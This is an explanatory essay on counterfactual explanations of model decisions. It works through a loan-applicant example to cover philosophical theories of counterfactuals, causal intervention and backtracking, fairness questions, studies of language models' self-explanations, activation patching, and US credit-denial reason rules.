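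One reading of counterfactual explanations treats inputs as possible worlds and the distance between inputs as dissimilarity between worlds. Wachter and colleagues describe an ideal counterfactual as a closest possible world, and *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), which develops a logic for these explanations, identifies the worlds in Lewis's theory with input vectors. For the refused applicant, the nearest approved input by straight-line distance has the values 35 and 25.

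Whether a counterfactual is true can also depend on how the theory treats ties. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, then 40 and 20, 35 and 25, and 30 and 30 are all equally close. Lewis allowed such ties. On his theory, it is false that if the model had approved the applicant, their income would have been higher, because in one of the closest worlds only their savings are higher. Stalnaker assumed that there is never more than one closest world, but the applicant's data don't determine which of these it is.

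A more serious objection is that distance between feature vectors isn't the same as similarity between worlds. Kit Fine's example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust," seems true. But a world where he presses the button and a fault stops the launch is much more like ours than one where the missiles launch, so a theory based on overall similarity counts the sentence as false.

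Lewis responded by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. But a distance between two feature vectors measures this last kind of similarity. By Lewis's standards, if the applicant had earned more beforehand, their savings wouldn't have to stay near 20.

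Some particular facts do stay fixed. If you decline to bet on a coin and it lands heads, it seems true that you would have won by betting on heads. The coin's landing didn't depend on your bet. But if a man always wears his hat in the rain and otherwise wears it at random, seeing him wear it on a rainy day doesn't let us conclude that he would have worn it on a dry one, because his wearing it depended on the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how cases like these led some philosophers to replace similarity with dependence between facts. The applicant's age likewise stays fixed because it doesn't depend on the input being changed, but their savings do depend on it and might have been different.

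Wachter and colleagues decline to say which distance between worlds is correct, so they can reply that they never offered a theory of similarity. This is a good reply for claims about the model, where "closest" is only a rule for choosing which of many true statements to show. It doesn't help with the claim that the applicant would have been approved, because that depends on what would have happened to their savings.

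### Changing a cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity with a causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others. Whatever the equations leave unexplained goes into background conditions, such as the 5 in the applicant's savings. As von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out, his method has three steps:

1. Work out the background conditions from what actually happened. An income of 30 and savings of 20 imply that the applicant's other circumstances contributed 5.
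2. Replace the equation for the variable in question with a new value. This is an intervention. Here it sets income to some value *i*, regardless of what normally determines income.
3. Recalculate everything else with the same background conditions. Savings become 0.5*i* + 5.

The model approves when the total reaches 60:

$$i + (0.5\,i + 5) = 60 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad i \approx 36.7, \qquad \text{savings} \approx 23.3.$$

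The applicant would have needed about 6.7 more in income, not 10, because the extra income would also have raised their savings by 3.3. An intervention affects only what is causally downstream of it, so giving the applicant another 10 in savings would have left their income at 30.

Wachter and colleagues say their method resembles Pearl's interventions more than Lewis's possible worlds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that the method doesn't intervene, because it leaves all the other features at their actual values. Both can be right if they are describing different systems. Entering a new income into the bank's model is an intervention that leaves savings unchanged, because nothing in the model makes savings depend on income. In the applicant's life savings do depend on income, so an intervention on income would have changed them too.

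To work out the effects of an intervention in the world, someone has to know the equations. The data used to train a model usually can't reveal them, since the same correlation between income and savings could arise in several ways. Finding the intervention that requires the least effort is also computationally hard. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that the search has to consider every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

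### Backtracking

An intervention breaks the usual link between an event and its causes. The alternative, which philosophers call backtracking, is to keep the causal laws and suppose that something earlier was different.

Pearl's example of a firing squad shows the contrast between intervening and backtracking. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. We then ask what would have happened if one of the riflemen hadn't fired. If we intervene, we imagine that his rifle jammed or that he disobeyed, so the other man still fires and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, we reason that because he always fires on the captain's signal, there can't have been a signal, or an order before it, so the prisoner lives.

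People use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants backtracked more often when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects.

For the refused applicant, backtracking keeps the rule that savings are half of income plus a personal amount. What changes are the background conditions, which are the circumstances that set income (*a*, actually 30) and the personal amount (*b*, actually 5). If the cost is the sum of the squared changes, the problem is

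$$\min_{a,\,b}\;(a-30)^2 + (b-5)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a + (0.5\,a + b) = 60.$$

Raising *a* by 1 adds 1.5 to the total, because savings rise too, while raising *b* by 1 adds only 1. The smallest change that works raises *a* and *b* in the ratio 1.5 to 1. Income rises by 4.6, to 34.6, the personal amount rises by 3.1, to 8.1, and savings come to 25.4.

Intervention and backtracking give different answers when we ask what the applicant's income would have been with savings of 30. Income stays at 30 under an intervention but rises to 34 under backtracking with the same cost, since a person with more savings has probably earned more.

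The table compares the answers for an approval.

| Method | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit income alone | 40 | 20 | What income would the model have accepted with the recorded savings? |
| Nearest edit of both | 35 | 25 | Which approved input is closest to the recorded one? |
| Intervene on income | 36.7 | 23.3 | How much more would the applicant have had to earn, given the effect on savings? |
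| Backtrack | 34.6 | 25.4 | What small differences in the applicant's circumstances would have led to approval? |

Every row adds up to 60, so the model approves them all, and running the model can't show which row to report. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions when a person wants to know what to change, and suggest backtracking when the person wants to understand or contest a decision. Backtracking also tends to produce more realistic inputs because it keeps the causal laws unchanged.

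The backtracking answer depends heavily on how much each change is penalized. If a change in the personal amount is penalized much more than a change in income, the answer approaches 36.7 and 23.3, the same as intervening on income. If a change in the circumstances behind income is penalized much more, it approaches 30 and 30. Fatemi and colleagues prove that one backtracking solution always matches the intervention if the features determine the background conditions exactly, as they do here.

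One drawback of that condition is that the causal laws don't rule out any input. An income of 40 with savings of 20 fits the laws if the personal amount is 0 instead of 5. Unless the background conditions are limited, backtracking only ranks the possibilities, using a measure that somebody has to choose. The method of Fatemi and colleagues also requires choosing a number λ, because it minimises the distance between the inputs plus λ times the distance between the background conditions. With squared distances, the applicant's income and savings become 35 and 25 at λ = 0, about 34.8 and 25.2 at λ = 1, and nearly 34.6 and 25.4 when λ is very large.

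Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention, but it also tells us less about causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three systems in which two variables, X and Y, always have the same value. In the first, X causes Y; in the second, Y causes X; and in the third, another factor causes both. Backtracking gives the same answers for all three. Someone deciding whether to look for a better-paid job to increase their savings needs to know which system applies, because a raise will do so only if income causes savings.

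### Holding other features fixed

Critics often complain that editing one feature at a time describes people who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with twenty years of employment. The edit to 40 and 20 is more realistic, since it describes someone who earns more than the applicant but has saved less of that income. Such people exist, though the applicant had no particular reason to become one.

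Wachter and colleagues anticipated the complaint. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that such models may not be needed when a person wants to check their records for mistakes. If a clerk typed 30 for an applicant who earned 40, correcting the error changes only the income and leaves savings at 20. The right counterfactual for that purpose edits income alone, unlike the intervention that gives 36.7 and 23.3.

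The main, more general reply is that a developer who wants to explain only the model can vary its features freely, because the direct causes of its output are the numbers in its input, and the developer can type in any combination of them. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, rely on this freedom, though they criticise counterfactuals on other grounds. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some change to X changes Y while all the other variables stay fixed. Holding the other features fixed is therefore part of the test for a direct cause rather than a shortcut.

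By this test, a valid counterfactual that changes one feature always identifies a cause of the model's decision. If it changes several features, we can treat the group as a single variable, and the group is a cause, though in a looser sense than Halpern's definition of an actual cause. But a group can pass the test even if some of its features had no effect, so we need to remove the unnecessary changes before using the group to draw a conclusion about each feature.

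A counterfactual explanation also does not identify every cause of a decision. A bank that wanted to hide the influence of race could define the distance between inputs so that any change of race counts as larger than any change in finances. As long as a financial change could also flip the decision, every explanation would be true and name a real cause without mentioning race. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know about the causes that the explanation leaves out.

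### One example without a rule

White and d’Avila Garcez have a different objection, which applies even if we only want to explain the model. On Woodward's account, explaining an outcome requires the actual values of its causes and a general rule for how the outcome changes when those causes change. The rule has to be at least approximately true and give the right result for the actual values and for some others. A counterfactual supplies one of the other cases but not the rule.

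Their example is Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000 and would have got a loan with $35,000. He can't tell from this whether the model's output changes gradually with salary or only when salary reaches exactly $35,000. He also can't tell whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA. They remark that no physicist would accept a list of such cases in place of an equation.

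The refused applicant has the same problem. Suppose a second model approves anyone earning at least 40 and ignores savings. It refuses the applicant, as the bank's model does, and a search that changes only income returns the same counterfactual for both models: an income of 40 and savings of 20. But another 10 in savings would also have led to approval under the bank's model, while no amount of savings would under the second. Someone who sees only the counterfactual can't tell which model is in use.

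White and d'Avila Garcez developed a method called CLEAR to supply the rule. It fits an equation to the model's outputs near the input, includes the counterfactuals among the data points, and reports how far the equation's output is from the model's at each counterfactual. In an example from the Adult income data, changing a person's marital status to married moved the model's score to 0.57. The equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

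An ordinary feature attribution doesn't automatically show how the output would change if the input were different. LIME fits a local equation but would have to be extended to produce counterfactuals. Shapley values aren't coefficients in such an equation, and White and d’Avila Garcez note that these values don't directly give the effect of changing a feature's value.

One reply is that a counterfactual is meant to be brief. It is also exact about the one case it describes, whereas a fitted equation with an error of 0.04 could put an input that scores 0.48 on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that the equation will sometimes be too complicated for a bank customer, and suggest a bar chart of feature weights plus some counterfactuals, which combines the two kinds of explanation.

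Their objection is convincing against the view that a single counterfactual explains how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual explains nothing. They accept that it can count as a causal explanation, though a shallow one, and it identifies a difference that would have been enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

### Changing a person's race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that counterfactuals about social categories are harder to interpret than counterfactuals about income. They imagine Nora, who earns $40,000 and has been turned down for a loan. "If Nora's income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan" is easy to interpret. To interpret "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan," we first have to decide what would have been different about her.

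Philosophers disagree about what race is. Some have treated it as a biological trait. Sceptics deny that races exist, so for them there is no race to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and that a person's race can't be separated from the social position that comes with it. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same makes sense only on the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

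They are right that the constructivist can't keep everything else the same. But constructivism does allow another counterfactual, in which people had classified Nora differently throughout her life. She might then have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another school and earned a different salary. It is very hard to say with any confidence what that life would have been like, but the question still makes sense.

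The claim about the model avoids most of this. A developer can change the stored code for race and run the model again, as Wachter and colleagues did with their law-school data, without any theory of what race is. If the decision flips, the model uses that entry. This is useful evidence of discrimination, but it doesn't show how Nora would have fared if she had been of another race. A model that ignores the entry may also still treat groups differently by relying on postcodes.

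Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that backtracking could suit questions of fairness, since some researchers doubt that it is meaningful to intervene on race or gender. Someone would still have to state which earlier conditions would have been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask developers to write down such assumptions in advance, including what they take race to be and why they think it reasonable to hold a person's other attributes fixed.

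### Saying which claim is meant

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends that demand to counterfactual explanations in general. It argues that many of them are "not false so much as under-specified". They leave out which alternatives were relevant, they hold causally dependent features fixed, and they offer advice without considering the person and the institution it is for. The proposed remedy is a "counterfactual contract", which states

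- the contrast, such as refused rather than approved
- the range of possibilities under consideration
- the causal assumptions
- the actions that count as admissible
- whether the decision rule is assumed to stay the same
- who is answerable to whom.

The criticism applies more to the sentences people receive than to Wachter and colleagues' definition, which requires all other variables to remain constant. Their example about an income of £45,000 leaves that condition out, and without it a reader can easily mistake a claim about the model for a claim about their own life.

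A fuller version for the refused applicant might be: "The model refused you. It would have approved you if your income had been recorded as £40,000 and your savings as £20,000. This ignores any effect a higher income would have on your savings, and the bank may change its rule." A developer who only wants to understand the model doesn't need the last sentence, but an applicant deciding whether to look for a better-paid job does, and would also want an estimate of how the higher income would affect their savings.

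A stated causal assumption can still be false. The figure of 36.7 depends on savings rising by half of any increase in income. If savings actually rise by only 0.3 of the increase, an applicant who reached an income of 36.7 would have savings of 22 and a total of 58.7, and the model would still reject the application.

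## Counterfactuals in text and from language models

The applicant's income could rise by 6.7 or by any other amount, but a text can change only by having whole words replaced, removed or added. No sentence lies halfway between calling a film dull and calling it clever, so a search can't move gradually towards the decision boundary and stop just past it, as it can with numbers. It has to try whole edits, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 500,000 single-word replacements and more than 100 billion two-word ones.

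### Editing a short review

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. "Dull" has a weight of −2, "clever" has a weight of 2, and words like "the" and "plot" have a weight of 0. The classifier calls "The plot was dull" negative, and replacing "dull" with "clever" makes it positive. Deleting "dull" instead would leave the fragment "The plot was", and the classifier's response to a fragment is a poor guide to how it treats real reviews.

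A slightly longer review has two one-word counterfactuals. Let "fine" weigh 1 and "superb" weigh 3.

| Review | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The acting was fine but the plot was dull | 1 − 2 = −1 | negative |
| The acting was fine but the plot was clever | 1 + 2 = 3 | positive |
| The acting was superb but the plot was dull | 3 − 2 = 1 | positive |

The two edits change the same number of words, but the second is closer to the original in meaning, because "superb" only strengthens "fine" while "clever" reverses "dull".

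An attribution for the original review gives "dull" −2 and "fine" +1, so "fine" makes the review's score more positive. Yet replacing "fine" with "superb" is enough to flip the label. The attribution can't show this because it scores only the words in the review, and "superb" isn't one of them. Edits to text also complicate the argument that a counterfactual is an attribution once the original has been subtracted. If an edit adds or removes a word, the positions in the two texts no longer match, so they can't be subtracted position by position. A developer can instead record which vocabulary words each text contains, but the difference then has an entry for "superb", which the attribution never scored.

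To avoid fragments, researchers often mask a word instead of deleting it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, put the placeholder "REDACTED" in the word's place and measure its influence as

$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}).$$

Here ŷ is the label the model gave the text x, p is the probability of that label, and x₋w is the text with the word w masked. The method masks the most influential word and has a language model fill the gap with a word that suits the second most likely label. For example, "I hate waking up early" becomes "I love waking up early".

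Masking or replacing the word that an attribution ranks as most influential can produce a counterfactual, but it often fails to change the label. In 1,000 social-media posts, masking that word changed the label in 34% of cases for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% for one with 13 billion. Replacing it changed the label in 33% and 44% of cases, respectively. Changing the top-ranked word alone usually wasn't enough to flip the decision, as with the top-ranked features in tabular data. Some of the failures may come from the method, since the placeholder is an unusual input and the replacement may be a poor choice.

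### Distance in words and in meaning

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use both kinds of distance. One of their examples is the negative review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Two edits make it positive:

- "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience" replaces three words.
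- "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" replaces four and deletes three.

Their closeness score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. If edits and length are both counted in words, the first edit scores 1 − 3/11 = 0.73 and the second scores 1 − 7/11 = 0.36.

To measure similarity in meaning, they use a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compare the directions of the two lists. This measure detects a change of subject well, but not a change of opinion. When Llama 3.1 70B edited film reviews to reverse its own verdict, it succeeded 82% of the time, and the edited reviews had an average similarity to the originals of 0.97 out of 1.

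### iFlip

A language model can propose fluent edits directly, which avoids searching through billions of replacements. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, combine this with a check on every edit. Their method, iFlip, uses one model to write edits and explains the decisions of another, a text classifier:

1. The classifier labels the original text, and the user chooses a different target label.
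2. The language model rewrites the text with the aim of getting the target label.
3. The classifier labels the rewritten text. If it gives the target label, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives the failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, the words with the highest attribution scores, or the language model's written criticism of the edit. Wang and colleagues tried four attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME.

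iFlip was tested on film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies or contradicts the second (the hypothesis). Compared with three earlier methods that also use language models, iFlip raised the rate of successful flips by a relative 78.8% on average, while similarity to the original fell by 4.95%. The gain in successful flips varied a lot. Using OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three language models, with SHAP feedback, iFlip flipped 97% of the film reviews, compared with 59% to 89% for the earlier methods. On news topics, it flipped 80%, compared with 31% to 51%.

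iFlip uses attribution to help find a counterfactual, much as COLA used Shapley values to help decide which changes to keep. The iFlip paper's comparison suggests that attribution helps very little. The table shows the percentage of labels flipped with OLMo2-7B under different kinds of feedback. The averages are calculated from the other columns.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited | Average |
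|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only further attempts | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Words chosen at random | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Words with the lowest SHAP scores | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.2 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Words with the highest SHAP scores | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| Written criticism | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 80.9 |

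For all four attribution methods, pointing to random words did better on average than pointing to the most important ones. Wang and colleagues list highly attributed words among iFlip's essential components. Their evidence is that, across the four methods, pointing to the most important words produced about 1% more flips than pointing to the least important ones, with 11% fewer edits. That supports a claim about smaller edits better than one about more flips. They give a likely reason for the weak effect: the language models often ignored the listed words and rephrased whole sentences.

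Repeated attempts seem to matter much more. With the same language model, FIZLE, an earlier method that makes only one attempt, flipped an average of 40% of labels, while repeated attempts without feedback flipped 75%. Stopping at the first success also helps, because later rewrites sometimes undo a flip.

### Asking a model to explain itself

In iFlip, an edit counts as a counterfactual only once it has changed the classifier's label. Someone using a language model can skip the search for such an edit by asking the model what change to the input would have altered its answer. The reply is only a prediction about the model's behaviour. To check it, the user has to submit the changed input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

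Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such predictions for seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had to judge

- whether a person earned more than $50,000, from their age and education
- whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
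- whether a patient had heart disease, from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each case was a short description in words, but its features could take only a limited number of values, so Mayne and colleagues could test every possible case, about 1,600 to 1,920 per task, and find the closest real counterfactual. Ordinary text has too many possible edits to test them all.

They asked for counterfactuals in two ways, requesting either a change that would flip the answer or the smallest such change.

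| Result | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped, income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Exact match with a closest counterfactual, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot by o3, house prices, as a share of the largest possible distance | 42% | 1% |

The overshoot is calculated only from edits that flipped the answer. When the models could make any change, they usually changed far too much. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the maximum for every feature 46% of the time: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That counterfactual is valid but shows almost nothing about which feature kept the original house below the threshold. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the answer, so most of their explanations were false.

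Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the models seemed to make no attempt to predict their own answers. None of 30 written chains of reasoning from the larger DeepSeek model included an explicit attempt, and instructions to try raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Inconsistent answers explain little of the failure, since 91% of Llama's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with distances can't be the whole cause either, because o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

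### Larger models and plainer edits

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a film review or a pair of sentences, made a minimal edit meant to reverse its own label, and labelled the edited text. The table shows the percentage of labels reversed, averaged over three ways of asking.

| Task | Smallest LLaMA | Largest LLaMA | Smallest Qwen | Largest Qwen |
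|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% | 89% | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | 20% | 89% | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points. This looks better than the 36% that Mayne and colleagues found, but the tasks differ in how exact an edit has to be. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a review well past the boundary, while an edit to a house's description has to give a specific floor area. Llama 3.3 70B flipped only 15% of its house-price answers when asked for the smallest change, though the LLaMA model that did well on film reviews was the same size. Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't know the closest counterfactual for any text, so they could show that the edits preserved much of the original, but not that a smaller edit would have failed.

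In both studies, asking for a minimal counterfactual didn't guarantee a valid one. Even the largest models in the later study failed on 6% to 13% of texts on average, so someone still has to run the edited text through the model being explained to check that the output changes.

In one prompting method that combined attribution with counterfactuals, the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then edited only those. Compared with the plain request, the edits were usually closer to the original, and more of them fell on words that people had marked as evidence. However, the flip rate rose in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and fell in the other 9, including all six for the three largest Qwen models. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a reader without better identifying what changes the model's answer.

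Doi and colleagues trained models to name the single most influential word in a text. The models then also wrote valid counterfactuals more often, although they had not been trained on any. This suggests that the two tasks draw on some of the same information about the model's behaviour.

### Tests on newer models

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 150 medical exam questions to six models, including the newer GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) worked. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, succeeded in 95 of its 150 attempts (63%), and the other five models succeeded in about 18% of theirs.

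In one success, the question asked for a dose of the blood thinner heparin for a patient weighing 50 kg. The correct dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000, so MedGemma doubled the weight to 100 kg. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, which didn't change the answer. Of all the failures, 57% left the answer unchanged and 26% changed too much about the case. Requiring a specific target answer makes this test harder than flipping a label, because any other wrong answer counts as a failure. Language models also judged whether the changes were plausible, and doctors didn't check this.

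Newer models do better when they can explain their answers in ordinary prose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer to the first. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

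But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. This one counterfactual input was enough to show that the model didn't follow the general rule its explanation seemed to state.

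*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that searches for such inputs automatically. It finds an odd response, generates a possible explanation, edits the prompt and samples new responses. Gemma 3 27B, for example, kept misstating the range of a short function that produces random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min" but didn't set a maximum and minimum. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b". Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the counterfactual here is a change in how often a response occurs rather than a single switch from one output to another.

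Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, including on kinds of prompt that weren't in their training data. However, a different model trained on the same examples predicted just as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models had special access to their own workings. Mayne, Kang and colleagues inferred that models do have such access, because a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The two results are compatible, since the first compares small models after this training and the second compares explanations from models that didn't have it.

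Neither study tests newer models on finding the smallest change in a setting where the closest counterfactual is known. The 36% for income therefore applies only to models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better or worse.

### Tracing a behaviour with pairs of prompts

Researchers who study the inside of language models use counterfactual inputs for another purpose. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts and copy part of its internal computation from one run into the other. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", followed by the same list of possible answers. The procedure has three runs:

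1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and store its activations, the numbers that each internal component computes. The answer is Italy.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt. The answer is France.
3. Run it on the Paris prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the Rome prompt, and see whether the answer moves towards Italy.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, score the result as

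$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{Paris}}}{\ell_{\text{Rome}} - \ell_{\text{Paris}}},$$

written here for the Rome example, where ℓ is the raw output for "Italy" in each run. If ℓ is 8 for the Rome prompt, 2 for the Paris prompt and 5 after patching, the component restores (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or half, of the difference.

Copying can go in either direction. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, copying the Paris activation into the Rome run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, and copying the Rome activation into the Paris run tests whether it is sufficient. These are the same two ideas applied earlier to features of the input.

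The second prompt determines what the scores measure. Wong and colleagues study multiple-choice questions, where they can swap either the letter of the correct option or its content. Swapping the letter helps find the components that attach a letter to the chosen option, while swapping the content helps find the components that choose the option. Their experiments suggest that the models choose an option soon after reading the list and attach the letter later.

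A counterfactual prompt doesn't have to be close to the original or change the answer. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) pairs "17+25=" with "30+47=" to test methods for finding where a model stores the 1 that it carries from 7 + 5. The second sum has nothing to carry, so copying the right activation from it into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Across many such pairs, the best methods produced the predicted answer in at most 46% of cases for Gemma 2 and 66% for Llama 3.1.

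In activation patching, the counterfactual is a contrast between two inputs, and the attribution is a set of scores for components inside the model. Neither is a kind of the other, because comparing two addition prompts doesn't show which component stores the carried 1, and a component's score doesn't show how to change a prompt. But the attribution depends on the contrast, just as a Shapley value depends on a baseline.

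Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Mueller and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does, usually improved the estimates. Even exact scores for single connections don't reliably show what happens when several change together, because the rest of the model can compensate. Researchers therefore also look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that performs the task. The usual test, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), is to patch everything outside the circuit and see whether the model's predictions stay nearly the same.

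A circuit that passes a test may be one of many that would. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked with other kinds too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the model's circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Finding different circuits for two kinds of input is therefore weak evidence that a model handles them differently, unless researchers have also tested each circuit on the other kind.

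## Choosing what to tell a person affected by a decision

A lender that refuses an application can explain the decision in two ways. It can list the main reasons, such as low savings and a short time in the current job, or it can give a counterfactual, such as an income that would have led to approval. In practice, the two explanations can name different features, and people who receive them make different plans, which suggests that a counterfactual is not merely a form of attribution.

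### The American list of reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it may list only factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal reason just because the link to creditworthiness is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car.

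The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for finding the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both pick out the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The refused applicant had an income of 30 and savings of 20, and the total of 50 was below the bank's threshold of 60. The averages in the table are invented.

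| Comparison group | Average income | Average savings | Shortfall in income | Shortfall in savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 32 | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| All applicants | 45 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

The first method ranks savings first, and the second ranks income first. In each row the shortfalls add up to the gap between the applicant's total and the group's average total, so this is attribution in the narrow sense, with an average person as the baseline. The counterfactual doesn't depend on the group, because an income of 40 with the same savings would have been enough whichever average the bank uses.

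The American rule therefore fits an attribution better than a counterfactual. The interpretation allows methods other than the two it describes if they give substantially similar results, but a counterfactual that changes only income leaves out savings, the larger shortfall in the first row. A lender could still add a counterfactual to its list of reasons.

The duty also applies when lenders use machine-learning models, although the CFPB withdrew two circulars about them on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In one, the CFPB had told lenders not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons when the items didn't accurately describe why someone assessed by a complex model was refused credit. The withdrawals left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three main amendments described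 in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination and special credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

### Choices that neither letter shows

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) treats both letters as "feature-highlighting explanations", because each mentions a few features and leaves out the rest. The lender chooses which features to mention, and the applicant can't see how it chose them.

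The change a counterfactual recommends depends heavily on how the lender scales the features. In their example, one lender's data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another's make $10,000 equivalent to a year. If both use the same model, and an applicant needs either $8,000 more income or another 1.2 years in the job, the first lender counts the raise as 1.6 years and recommends waiting, while the second counts it as 0.8 years and recommends the raise.

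Barocas and colleagues make the same objection to lists of reasons, arguing that any comparison between features needs a common scale. The objection is less convincing for the two official American methods, because a scoring system already expresses every factor in points. The hidden choice in those methods is the comparison group, and changing it reversed the order of the reasons in the table.

The two letters also have different purposes. Someone who wants a better decision next time needs to hear about features that are easy to change, while someone who wants to know what counted against them may most need to hear about a feature they can't change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that hides the influence of race could leave the applicant believing they had control over the outcome. That would be a serious failing in a letter that an anti-discrimination law requires.

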